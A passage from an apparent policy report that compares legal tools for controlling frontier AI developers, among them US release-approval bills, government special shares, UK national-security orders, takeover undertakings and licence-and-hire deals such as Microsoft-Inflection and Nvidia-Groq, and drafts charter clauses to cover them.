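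All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no deadline for a decision, no standard of proof such as "more likely than not", and no appeal. If a bill doesn't mention appeals, a developer could normally still challenge a refusal under the Administrative Procedure Act. The judge would mainly ask whether the agency had acted reasonably on the evidence it had.

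| Proposal | Test for blocking a model | Who decides | Deadline | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | The model is dangerous; no binding federal safety standards | Commerce | None reported | Ordinary court review, unless the bill changes it |
| MONITOR | The developer has not obtained approval | Commerce | None reported | Ordinary court review, unless the bill changes it |
| SAFE AI | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | The Commerce Secretary | None reported | Ordinary court review, unless the bill changes it |
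| Anthropic's draft | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court, at Commerce's request | None reported | A higher court, under the usual rules |

The biggest difference between MONITOR and Anthropic's draft is who bears the burden of proof. Suppose testers think there is a one-in-five chance that a model would let an amateur shut down a power grid. Under MONITOR, the regulator could probably withhold approval until the developer showed that the model was safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release the model unless Commerce persuaded a judge to stop it. The Next Web reported in October that Commerce would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. A one-in-five chance of an attack at some unknown date might not meet that standard.

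Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from releasing the model. This flaw is serious but would be easy to fix. Anthropic's wish to have a judge decide is easier to defend, because Commerce had forced it to withdraw two models that June and a judge is harder to pressure than an official.

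A special share is closer to MONITOR than to Anthropic's draft, because the holder does not have to prove anything unless the charter requires it. A charter could combine the two by letting Commerce veto a release and having an independent panel review the veto soon afterwards.

### A special share or a licence

A licence looks like a better tool than a special share for controlling releases, because it would also bind the developer's rivals. If the government negotiated a separate share with each of five companies, each charter might define a dangerous model differently.

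A special share is also designed to control corporate acts that need formal approval from the board or shareholders, such as mergers and charter amendments, but a release may need only a manager's decision. Declaring a release void would do no more good than voiding a transfer of weights, and it might leave innocent customers such as hospitals unsure whether their contracts were valid. The charter would therefore have to let the holder seek an urgent court order to switch the model off.

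A statute requiring identical shares would put every developer under the same rules. But if Congress could agree on that, it could instead pass a licensing law, which would have the same effect without changing any company's charter.

The best argument for using a share is that it could exist before Congress passes a law. OpenAI or Anthropic could create one by amending its charter, if those who control the company agreed. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law in January 2027, most of it would not take effect until July 2028. The Commerce Secretary would, however, get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. A release clause could apply in the meantime and expire when a licensing law took effect.

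A share can also apply to models that the developer has not released, because the charter can cover training and internal use. This gives it an advantage over MONITOR's approval requirement, which Hashim and colleagues describe as applying only at release. It has little advantage over the SAFE AI Act, which would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well. That bill would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, a power no special share has included. A release clause therefore makes sense as a temporary measure, mainly for a developer clearly ahead of its rivals.

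### One decision under a draft clause

A release clause might read as follows:

> The company may not deploy a listed model without the holder's written consent. A model is listed if it can complete any task in the schedule with its safeguards off and at its most powerful setting. Deploying a model means connecting it to the open internet, giving outsiders access to it, or publishing its weights. The holder must answer within 30 days of receiving a complete notice. If the holder does not answer, the company may offer the model from its own computers but may not publish the weights.

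The table follows a hypothetical model through the process, assuming that Commerce holds the share and that the schedule lists the ability to take over a well-defended company network without human help.

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| February 26 | The developer's own tests show that its new model can take over the network |
| March 1 | The responsible officer sends Commerce the results, the release plan and access to the model |
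| March 4 | CAISI confirms that the notice is complete and starts testing |
| March 24 | CAISI reports that its testers got past the safeguards in 6 of 20 attempts |
| March 29 | The developer replies to the findings |
| March 31 | Commerce refuses a general release but allows a preview for 20 software firms that will use the model to fix flaws |
| April 2 | The developer asks a panel with security clearances to review the refusal |
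| April 12 | The panel finds that the model is listed and that Commerce followed the procedure, so the refusal stands |
| April 13 | The developer submits stronger safeguards, and Commerce has ten days to answer |
| April 22 | CAISI's testers fail in all of 100 new attempts, and Commerce consents |

The process takes 52 days, slightly longer than the government had access to GPT-5.6 before its full release. The second round of testing needs more attempts than the first because a few unsuccessful attempts to get past the safeguards are weak evidence that they work. If the safeguards still failed one time in ten, testers who made 20 attempts would have about a 12% chance of missing the problem. With 100 attempts, the chance would be less than 1 in 30,000.

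If Commerce had not answered by March 31, the developer could have released the model to its customers on April 1. CAISI's findings would still have been useful, because the developer would have known that the safeguards were weak and could have been liable for ignoring the warning.

If a rival without a special share released an equally capable model on April 5, the refusal would protect almost nobody. The clause should therefore let the panel lift the refusal once a comparable model is publicly available. That would be fair to the developer, but the least careful company could then decide when the veto stopped working.

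## British orders and takeover undertakings for technology firms

Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, in force since January 2022, Britain can block or attach conditions to the sale of an AI company without owning a share in it. The Act applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, and to licences of technology as well as sales of companies. Britain has also relied on takeover undertakings, which are binding promises by a buyer about what it will do with a company after buying it.

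### How the Act works

The minister who decides these cases, currently the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, can act only if someone has gained control of a company or an asset (a "trigger event") or is planning to. Buyers gain control of a company when their percentage of the shares or votes rises above 25%, rises above 50%, or reaches 75%. If an AI company has 1,000 shares, a buyer who goes from 240 to 260 crosses a threshold, but one who goes from 260 to 490 does not. A buyer also gains control by acquiring enough votes to pass or block a class of shareholder resolution, or any right that lets it materially influence the company's policy.

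In 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, a buyer must notify the government and wait for approval before crossing one of the share or voting thresholds. Material influence alone does not require notice. Once officials accept the notice, the process runs as follows:

1. The minister has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in for a full assessment.
2. The assessment lasts 30 working days, and the minister can add 45 more if there seems to be a security risk.
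3. Any further extension needs the buyer's agreement.

A difficult deal can take 105 working days, or 21 weeks, even without an agreed extension. Time the parties spend answering formal requests for information does not count toward that total. During the assessment, the minister can make an interim order that bars the parties from doing anything that might prejudice the decision, such as handing over source code.

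The minister then either clears the deal or makes a final order. To make one, the minister must be satisfied that a security risk is more likely than not, and must reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The order can block the deal, reverse it or impose conditions. It lasts until the date stated in it or until a minister revokes it.

If a buyer completes a deal without the required approval, the deal is void. Unless the buyer has a reasonable excuse, it also commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The minister can instead fine a business up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of £50 billion could be fined up to £2.5 billion. Breaking a final order carries the same penalties, plus up to £50 million a day for a company of that size.

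The minister can also call in deals that nobody had to notify. The minister must act within six months of learning of a deal and within five years of it happening. The five-year limit does not apply if the buyer was required to notify the deal and didn't.

Ministers rarely intervene in deals. Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *It's that time of the year again*, report that the government received 1,324 notifications in the year to March 2026, about 16% more than the year before. It called in 54 of those it reviewed. Bristows, a law firm, counts another six deals that had not been notified, which officials found by monitoring the market. The government made nine final orders, and only one prohibited a deal. Five of the nine involved British investors. Chinese investors were behind 2% of the accepted notifications but 30% of the call-ins.

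Officials also found 42 cases in which a buyer might have broken the law by completing a deal without approval. They imposed no penalties and asked for reassurance that it wouldn't happen again. Most of these buyers may have misunderstood the rules, but the Act's large fines are still untested as a deterrent.

### The definition of an AI company

The current list of sectors dates from 2021. Its AI entry covers work on AI for identifying or tracking objects, people or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. A frontier developer would almost certainly be covered, because its models recognise images and find flaws in software.

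In March 2026 the government promised to narrow the entry to companies that create or modify AI systems (UK government, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, 2026). A company that only uses another firm's AI under licence would no longer be covered. Some of those consulted wanted a threshold based on computing power, but the government's planned changes did not include one. The new definition needs secondary legislation, and in July Mitchell and colleagues described the reform as in a "hiatus".

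### The order to sell Newport Wafer Fab

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese parent, owned 14% of Newport Wafer Fab in South Wales and bought the other 86% on July 5, 2021. The Act was not yet in force, but it covers deals from November 12, 2020 onward. The government called in the purchase for review in May 2022. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2022) describes a six-month review with several extensions.

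On November 16, 2022, the minister ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86% of the company. The UK government's *Publication of notice of Final Order* (2022) gives two reasons. First, the factory might resume work on compound semiconductors, which could undermine British capabilities. These semiconductors are made from more than one element and have uses that ordinary silicon chips don't. Second, the factory's location could give Nexperia access to the expertise of neighbouring chip firms, and the factory's links with those firms might keep them out of future security projects.

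Both reasons concern what might happen later. A government could similarly object to an AI laboratory's buyer because of a model the laboratory hasn't trained yet.

Nexperia complained that two earlier security reviews had cleared the deal, that the government had "entirely ignored" its proposed remedies, and that officials had never visited the site, according to eeNews Europe's *Nexperia forced to sell Newport Wafer Fab stake*. The American chipmaker Vishay bought the factory in 2024 through its subsidiary Siliconix. The government made a final order on that purchase too, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of Neptune 6 Ltd by Siliconix Inc* (2024).

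Nexperia had owned the whole factory for 16 months when the British government issued its order. A company that had bought an AI developer would have had ample time to copy its model weights in that period.

### The Manchester licence

The University of Manchester case is closer to a transfer of model weights, because nobody was buying a company. The university had developed SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7, camera chips that process images on the sensor itself. Under a licence agreement, it would have kept the technology, and Beijing Infinite Vision Technology could have made and sold products based on it.

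The minister blocked the licence on July 20, 2022. The UK government's *Publication of notice of final order* (2022) explains that the technology had both civilian and military uses and might help build defence capabilities that endangered Britain. Stevens & Bolton's *First blocking of asset deal under NSI Act* (2022) identifies the licence as the first transaction the government blocked under the Act.

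Six months later the minister relaxed the order slightly. According to the UK government's *Publication of notice of final order variation* (2023), the university may now share the technology in certain circumstances if the minister agrees. This right of consent is much like the one a special share would give the government over a developer's weights.

The Act can cover licences because it defines assets broadly. They include "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, and the Act lists algorithms, source code and software as examples. It doesn't list model weights, but they are clearly valuable information. Someone gains control of such an asset by acquiring a right that lets them use it, or use it more than before. The price doesn't matter, so the Act would cover the cheap licence to a foreign partner that the Rolls-Royce wording would probably miss.

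An AI developer's charter could borrow this definition, with an exception for ordinary customers. Otherwise, a law firm that paid to use a chatbot might count as gaining control of the model.

The definition also has a gap, because a trigger event requires somebody to acquire a right. If a developer copies its weights to its own data centre abroad, no new person can use them, so there is no trigger event.

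The government also depended on the university to tell it about the licence, since notice is currently compulsory only for purchases of companies. But Section 6 lets ministers extend this requirement to listed kinds of asset by regulation. Britain could therefore require anyone acquiring a frontier model's weights to get approval first, without asking any developer for a special share. An unapproved licence would be void, and the recipient would risk a large fine if it did business in Britain.

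### Conditions instead of a block

A final order can impose significant conditions on a deal without blocking it, as happened with the British chip designer Agile Analog. Delin Ventures, an existing investor, bought another 48.9% of the company's shares, taking its stake to at least 75%. The UK government's *Acquisition of an additional 48.9% shareholding in Agile Analog Limited* (2025) summarises the order, which regulates who sits on Agile Analog's board and how the board takes decisions, and requires some directors to have security clearance. The companies must also notify the government before Agile Analog transfers assets or intellectual property to Delin.

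The minister cannot refuse such a transfer under the published conditions. But a transfer may itself be a trigger event, so advance notice gives the minister time to call it in and freeze it with an interim order. A government could supervise an AI developer quite extensively by combining a notice requirement with these powers.

The order on Plessey Semiconductors, a British maker of tiny displays, deals more with day-to-day security. In May 2026 the minister approved Haylo Labs' purchase of the company on conditions about information, buildings and staff, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of Plessey Semiconductors Limited by Haylo Labs Limited* (2026). The parties must also notify the government of certain business decisions. Similar conditions at an AI developer could require guarded computers and vetted engineers.

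But the minister could impose these conditions only because the companies were changing hands. A developer whose ownership stayed the same could have terrible security for years without giving the minister any grounds for an order.

### Challenging an order in court

Future Technology Devices International (FTDI) is a British chip company whose products are used in critical infrastructure. FTDI Holding, a company owned by Chinese funds, bought 80.2% of it in December 2021. The government called in the purchase in November 2023 and a year later ordered FTDI Holding to sell its stake.

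FTDI Holding challenged the order in the High Court. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the company argued, among other things, that the government had called the deal in too late, that a forced sale was disproportionate, and that the order did not give enough reasons. The court refused to suspend the order while it considered the case. Ashurst's *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order* reports that the court dismissed the claim on July 25, 2025. The investment firm LetterOne had already lost the first such challenge.

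British judges can examine the whole decision, unlike American judges, who cannot review the President's finding that a foreign takeover threatens national security. The difference may be small in practice. The law firm BCLP says anyone trying to overturn a decision made on security grounds faces a "considerable hurdle".

The government approved a new buyer, Willow Vision, on July 1, 2026, four and a half years after the original purchase. But it imposed conditions on payments and on communications between the parties because FTDI's past ownership could still pose a risk to infrastructure, according to the UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026). The delay was unusually long because the original purchase predated the Act, under which a buyer today would need approval first.

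### What SoftBank promised about Arm

The Takeover Code, the rulebook for bids for British public companies, lets a buyer make two kinds of statement about its plans. A statement of intention only has to be honest when the buyer makes it. A post-offer undertaking is voluntary, but binding once given (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2016). The Takeover Panel, which runs the Code, introduced these undertakings after rows over Kraft's purchase of the chocolate maker Cadbury and Pfizer's failed bid for the drug company AstraZeneca.

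SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, gave the first ones in July 2016, when it offered £24.3 billion for Arm. Arm is based in Cambridge and designs the processors in most of the world's smartphones. SoftBank promised to:

- keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge for five years;
- at least double Arm's British workforce within five years, from 1,749 to 3,498;
- keep the proportion of technical employees at 76.7%;
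- employ more people outside Britain at the end of the five years than at the start.

City A.M.'s *How SoftBank won “national interest” backing from Theresa May* explains that the rule on technical employees stopped SoftBank from meeting its target by hiring low-paid staff such as cleaners. The accountancy firm Grant Thornton supervised the promises, according to City A.M.'s *SoftBank confirms creation of 1,700 UK jobs*. Enforcement was up to the Panel rather than ministers. If SoftBank had broken its promises, the Panel could have asked a court to order it to comply, as Conventus Law (2016) notes.

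SoftBank kept its promise on British jobs. UKTN's *Arm cuts 40% of UK jobs created by SoftBank's 2016 pledge* (2022) reports that Arm had more than 3,500 British employees in 2021. But none of the promises prevented a resale, and in September 2020, a year before the undertakings expired, SoftBank agreed to sell Arm to the American chipmaker Nvidia.

In April 2021, the government had to use another law, the Enterprise Act 2002, to intervene on national security grounds in Nvidia's planned purchase of Arm from SoftBank, according to *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry* by the CMA, Britain's competition authority. Nvidia dropped the deal in February 2022 after regulators opposed it, and SoftBank decided to list Arm on a stock exchange instead (King, 2022, *Nvidia to withdraw from acquisition of SoftBank's Arm*).

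Arm announced hundreds of job cuts the next month. By October 2022 it had cut about 40% of the British jobs it had added under the pledge. Arm told City A.M. that its headcount matched its needs after a restructuring and the separation of one of its businesses (*Chip designer Arm's workforce nearly halves despite SoftBank promise*). If UKTN's figure is right, Arm still had about 2,800 British employees, 60% more than in 2016.

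In September 2023 Arm listed its shares in New York, although British ministers had lobbied for London. The undertakings had expired two years earlier and had never covered a listing. Arm's headquarters are still in Cambridge.

The undertakings worked for what they covered, partly because an accountant can verify the number of employees. A promise not to copy weights abroad would be much harder to supervise. Grant Thornton would have needed engineers who could inspect the developer's computers, and SoftBank would have needed to give them access.

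### DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders reportedly got Google to agree to an ethics board, but the British government obtained nothing comparable to SoftBank's undertakings. That kind of undertaking did not exist yet, and the Takeover Code would not normally have covered a private company like DeepMind. The Enterprise Act could in principle have applied, but DeepMind had so little revenue that the sale probably fell below the usual thresholds.

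Under today's law, the minister could have called in Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Google would probably have had to notify the government first. DeepMind was then best known for software that taught itself to play Atari games, and lawyers might have argued over whether that counted as AI for either identifying objects or robotics. The definition the government proposed in 2025 and 2026 would remove this doubt, because DeepMind was plainly creating AI systems.

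The minister would probably not have blocked the deal, since Google was an American buyer and DeepMind needed its money and computers. More likely, the minister could have imposed conditions like Agile Analog's, including notice before DeepMind transferred technology to its parent. Those conditions could still be in force, whereas a five-year undertaking would have expired in 2019, before ChatGPT was released.

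The minister can no longer call in the 2014 sale, because the five-year limit has passed. New events at Google DeepMind could still give the minister a say:

- **A sale to another company.** The buyer would need approval, and the minister could block the sale or attach conditions.
- **A reorganisation inside Google.** Moving the British company to a different subsidiary can require notice even though the ultimate owner stays the same. McFadden (2025), then the responsible minister, announced plans to drop this requirement for certain reorganisations. Mitchell and colleagues found it unclear a year later whether the government would go ahead.
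- **A licence of a new model to Google's American parent.** Section 10 suggests that this can count as an acquisition even though the parent already controls DeepMind. The minister could then call it in, but nobody would have to report it.

The third power may be of limited use if Google's American companies already own the models that its London researchers help to train, because DeepMind would then have nothing to transfer.

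The Act gives the minister no power over events that involve no acquisition, though some of these might matter more. Google could move the researchers to California, close the London laboratory or stop training models in Britain. A special share in the British company could cover the closure and the end of training, but Google has no reason to offer one. Parliament could require one by law, but Google might then bring a claim under an investment treaty, if one applied.

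### Orders, undertakings and special shares compared

| | Statutory order | Takeover undertaking | Special share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the state obtains it | A deal creates a security risk | The buyer volunteers it, perhaps under pressure | Law, bargain or gift |
| Duration | Until its end date or until a minister revokes it | A fixed period; five years at Arm | As long as the share exists, unless its terms set an earlier date |
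| Events that are not deals | Only as conditions attached to an earlier deal | Only what the buyer promised | Any act on the list |
| Enforcement | Fines, prison and court orders; some unapproved deals are void | The Takeover Panel, through the courts if necessary | Acts without consent may be void; the holder can seek a court order |
| Court review | Judges can review an order but rarely overturn one | The Panel rules first, and courts seldom interfere | Depends on the terms and the holder |

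An order has the strongest enforcement because breaching it can lead to prison. Under a special share, a manager who copied the weights without consent would breach the company's charter but could not be imprisoned for that breach alone. If the state created the share by statute, it could add criminal penalties like those for breaching a British order.

After a final order, the British government can also give the company loans, guarantees or other financial help, a power that no special share discussed so far has included. If a developer were running out of money and had only one buyer, a holder with only a veto might have to choose between accepting an unsuitable owner and letting the developer go bankrupt and lose its researchers to rivals.

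The government can also combine these instruments. When Royal Mail's parent company was sold to its Czech buyer, the government obtained a special share and made a final order, which appears in the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). For a British AI developer, an order could set security standards at the time of a sale, and a special share could cover later decisions that involve no buyer.

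An American special share might itself fall under the Act, which covers foreign companies that supply services to people in Britain, as OpenAI does. Creating the share would be a trigger event if it let the Commerce Department materially influence OpenAI's policy. Commerce would not have to notify the British government, and a British minister could call in the share only if they saw a security risk. A call-in seems unlikely between allies, and a narrow list of vetoes would make it even less likely.

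## Deals that avoid a change of control

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost everyone at Inflection, a small American AI developer, and licensed its technology. It did not buy the company, so a special share that covered only a sale would have given the government no say. Google and Nvidia have since made similar deals. A frontier developer's charter would need definitions broad enough to cover such deals.

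### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection trained its own models and ran a chatbot called Pi. Microsoft paid $620 million to license the models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still use the models and license them to others. Inflection also kept Pi and appointed a new chief executive, but it had lost most of the people who could build its next model.

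Britain's competition authority, the CMA, can review a merger only if two "enterprises" have come under common ownership or control. Microsoft argued that this had not happened. The employees had each chosen to resign, no job offer depended on anyone else accepting one, and Inflection still owned its products. The CMA disagreed, for reasons it gave in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024):

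1. British law defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so Microsoft could acquire one without acquiring a company.
2. Hiring people and buying equipment on the open market does not normally count. The buyer must gain something extra because the people and assets had already worked together.
3. Microsoft did gain something extra. It got a team with shared know-how and existing projects, which carried on its consumer AI work inside Microsoft.
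4. The team's know-how would have been enough by itself, because a model soon becomes obsolete without people to develop it. The licence strengthened the case.
5. The separate job offers made no difference to the economic reality. Microsoft had also made the promise not to sue a condition of the offers.

That promise matters for drafting a special share because a charter can't stop employees from resigning, but it can forbid the company from signing a waiver or a licence without the state's consent. Microsoft told the CMA that it wanted the licence so that its new employees could use their know-how without risking a lawsuit. A buyer without that protection would have to accept the risk or hire fewer people.

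The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Pi had few users and rivals did not see it as much of a threat. By then, the team had been at Microsoft for about five months.

### Google and Windsurf

Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, agreed in May 2025 to sell itself to OpenAI for $3 billion. The sale fell through after Microsoft refused to make an exception to its contract with OpenAI, according to Thurrott's *Thanks, Microsoft! Google Snags Top Windsurf Talent After Nixed OpenAI Deal*. If so, the contract gave Microsoft something close to a veto over an acquisition by OpenAI.

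On Friday, July 11, Google announced that it was hiring Windsurf's chief executive, a co-founder and a small group of staff. It reportedly paid $2.4 billion for them and a non-exclusive licence, and took no stake in the company (Bloomberg, *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent*, 2025). By Monday another AI company, Cognition, had agreed to buy the product, the brand and the remaining team (VentureBeat, *Remaining Windsurf team and tech acquired by Cognition, makers of Devin*). A special shareholder with 21 days to respond to Google's deal would still have had most of that time left when Cognition made its own.

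### Nvidia, Groq and Poolside

In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, and hired Groq's founder, president and core engineers. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* records a price of $17 billion, rather than the $20 billion often given in press reports, with $4 billion payable within a year. Nvidia valued the existing technology at only $2.5 billion. It recorded $14.4 billion, about 85% of the price, as goodwill, which it attributed mainly to the workforce and the technology's future development. A veto that covered only existing technology would have missed most of what Nvidia paid for.

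Nvidia's August 2026 deal with Poolside is closer to one with a frontier developer, because Poolside trained its own models. The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* reports that the $6 billion licence covers the software Poolside used to build them. Nvidia also offered jobs to 109 employees. Poolside's chief executive had said a month earlier that fewer than 115 engineers and researchers worked on its model, so Nvidia may have wanted nearly all of them. The three founders are staying at Poolside. Nvidia is investing $1 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before the investment, which would buy about 7.7% of the company, and few definitions of control cover a stake that small.

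The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act requires companies to report large mergers to the US government before completing them. The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) that officials have never treated a non-exclusive licence as an asset under the Act, whatever its price. Hiring people doesn't count either. Groq's deal therefore needed no advance review.

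An anti-avoidance rule requires officials to ignore any device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act and judge the deal by its substance. They used it against Canon, which wanted to buy Toshiba's medical business in March 2016, before regulators had time to approve the purchase. Toshiba created new classes of shares. A company formed for the deal took the only voting shares then in issue, while Canon paid $6.1 billion for one non-voting share and options on the ordinary shares. Canon exercised the options that December, after getting approval. The American agencies argued that Canon had become the real owner when it paid. Each company settled for $2.5 million, about 0.04% of the price, and a fine that small would probably do little on its own to deter similar deals.

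HSF Kramer thinks the rule should not reach the Groq deal, because the licence and the hiring had real economic effects and Groq is still in business. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), in *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to NVIDIA on Groq Deal*, suspect that the companies designed the deal to escape review. They also argue that Groq's technology is worth much less to other licensees now that the people who would have improved it work for Nvidia. They seem right about the technology, but its lower value doesn't prove that the companies meant to avoid review. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026).

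A charter should avoid this argument by listing the results that need consent, so the state would not have to prove why a company chose a particular structure.

### Nexperia

Nexperia, the Dutch chipmaker that Britain had ordered to sell Newport Wafer Fab, had belonged to the Chinese company Wingtech for years. In September 2025, although no one was buying Nexperia, the Dutch government feared that Zhang Xuezheng, who had founded Wingtech and ran Nexperia, was moving technology and production out of Europe.

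On September 30 the economy minister used a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to bar Nexperia and its subsidiaries, for up to a year, from changing their assets, intellectual property, operations or staff without permission. The state took no shares, and ordinary production could continue. The order worked much like a temporary special share with a very broad list of vetoes.

In a separate case over Zhang's conduct, Nexperia's European managers, including its chief legal officer, asked the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which hears company disputes, to intervene, alleging serious mismanagement and a personal conflict of interest. Yicai Global's *Wingtech's Shares Fall After Chinese Firm Loses Dutch Court Case* reports that in October the court suspended Zhang and gave the votes on Wingtech's shares to an independent trustee. The minister, who could only block decisions,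 had no power to replace the people making them.

China responded in early October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which package most of its chips. Carmakers around the world ran short of these cheap chips, which control headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes (ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* (2026)). The minister suspended the order on November 19, after China had begun allowing exports again. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control, and the dispute between the European and Chinese halves of the business continued.

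In February 2026 the court ordered a formal investigation and kept Zhang suspended. Sterling and Meijer, of Reuters, quote the judges as saying the situation "primarily calls for stability". Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption* reported that the investigation could take more than six months, after which the court would decide whether there had been mismanagement. Wingtech has responded with a court case and a claim under an investment treaty. The court case had not opened for trial when Nexperia (2026) commented on it in May.

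A special share could have required Nexperia to seek the government's consent before moving technology, so the government might not have needed an emergency order. The share would not have removed China's leverage, because the packaging plants were already in China. An AI developer that relied on a foreign data centre for much of its computing would be similarly exposed, so the government's consent matters most before the company builds or rents such a site.

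### Intel's warrant

The American government used a financial penalty instead of a veto when it took its stake in Intel in August 2025. Along with the shares, it received a five-year warrant, a right to buy more shares at a fixed price. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) confirms that the government can buy up to 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips.

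If Intel sold most of the foundry while its shares traded at $100, the government could buy shares for $80 less than they were worth, a gain of about $19.2 billion at the other shareholders' expense. At $25, roughly the price when the deal was signed, the gain would be $1.2 billion, and at $20 or less there would be none. The deterrent is therefore weakest when Intel is doing badly, which is when it would be most tempted to sell.

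A warrant gives officials fewer chances to ask for favours than a veto does, because nobody needs their consent. But a buyer who wants the business badly enough can cover the cost. The 51% test also lets Intel sell 49% of the foundry, or license its manufacturing methods and let its engineers leave, without triggering the warrant.

A percentage test would not suit model weights, because a developer keeps its own copy when it gives one away. But a warrant might work well as a backup to a veto. It could let the government buy shares cheaply if the developer transferred weights without consent, and the threat of dilution would give shareholders a reason to watch the managers.

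### A plain-language draft

The charter could require the company to get the holder's consent before it does, agrees to or helps with anything on the following lists. The rules would apply only to new rights, not to those that Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's Foundation already have.

Someone gains **control** by acquiring:

- more than 25% of the votes, or more than 50%;
- the right to appoint or remove at least a quarter of the directors;
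- a veto over the company's budget, chief executive, acquisitions or models;
- a contract that gives them a say in any of those decisions;
- the right, as a creditor or computing supplier, to cut off money or computing power that the company could not replace within six months, unless the company has broken the contract or there is a security emergency or legal duty.

The company makes a **transfer** by:

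- giving anyone a copy of the weights of its best models or the code that trains them;
- letting anyone use its weights, code or unpublished research to develop their own models, even under a non-exclusive licence;
- granting an exclusive licence to anything else it needs to train or sell its models;
- storing or running the weights on computers abroad, including its own;
- helping an employer to hire its chief executive, its head of research or more than a tenth of its technical staff within a year.

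"Helping" would mean granting a licence, giving up a right to sue, or accepting payment in connection with the hiring.

Five further rules would make the lists harder to avoid:

- **Parent companies.** A change of control at a parent counts as a change of control at the developer.
- **Linked steps.** Deals with the same buyer or its partners within two years count as one deal.
- **New subsidiaries.** A subsidiary must adopt these rules before it receives weights or code, and selling its shares to outsiders counts as a transfer.
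- **New shares.** An option, a convertible loan or a new class of share counts as if its owner had already used every right it carries.
- **Insolvency.** The company needs consent before it pledges weights or code to a lender, and nobody may sell them in a bankruptcy without consent.

The rule on computing suppliers responds to a concern raised by Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. When the CMA examined the partnership, it looked at Microsoft's exclusive licence and its right of first refusal on new computing capacity. Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* explains that the CMA expected Microsoft to be less able to use computing supply to pressure OpenAI as OpenAI became freer to buy elsewhere. The draft's six-month test rests on the same idea, that a supplier has much less power over a customer who can leave.

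The period for linking steps needs to be fairly long, because a developer could move its staff and code abroad and only later look for a buyer. The AI company Manus, for example, moved from China to Singapore before agreeing to a sale to Meta. A two-year period would cover such a sequence only if the sale followed quickly. The move itself would still need consent if the developer took the weights abroad.

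The company cannot prevent some of these events. If a buyer acquired 30% of the votes on the stock market, the charter could cancel the buyer's votes above 25%, much as Britain once did at its regional electricity companies. If somebody bought the parent, the charter could suspend the parent's votes and its access to the weights until the holder agreed. Insolvency is harder to handle because an American bankruptcy judge can approve a sale of assets without a shareholder vote and might not feel bound by the charter. Congress would probably have to put the rule for insolvency into a statute.

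### Testing the draft on real deals

In the table, the chip companies' designs correspond to weights and training code. The last row is hypothetical because Intel has not sold its foundry.

| Deal | Would a veto on selling the company apply? | Which draft rule would apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | No | Licence to develop models; help with hiring |
| Google and Windsurf | No | Licence; help with hiring the chief executive |
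| Nvidia and Groq | No | Licence; help with hiring the chief executive |
| Nvidia and Poolside | No | Licence of training code; help with hiring over a tenth of technical staff |
| Canon and Toshiba's medical business | Perhaps not until Canon used its options | New shares |
| Nexperia under Wingtech | No | Copies of technology sent abroad |
| Intel selling most of its foundry | No | New subsidiaries, if the foundry is one |

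A rule limited to exclusive licences would have missed all four licence-and-hire deals. The draft needs to test both how many employees leave and whether senior people are among them, because a rule that only counted employees might have missed Windsurf, where Google hired a small group, and a rule that only covered senior people would have missed Poolside, where the founders stayed.

It covers only part of the Nexperia case, because the Dutch government also worried about production lines being moved, which is different from designs being copied. An AI developer's charter would therefore still need the training-run clause adapted from US Steel's rule on plants.

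Refusing a deal does not always help. Poolside told its investors that it lost a cluster of 40,000 chips after failing to raise $2 billion for it in six weeks. Vetoing Nvidia's offer would not have recovered the chips or prevented the engineers from resigning. The holder might do better to approve such a deal on condition that the buyer accepts the same limits on copying the code.

### What the rules should leave alone

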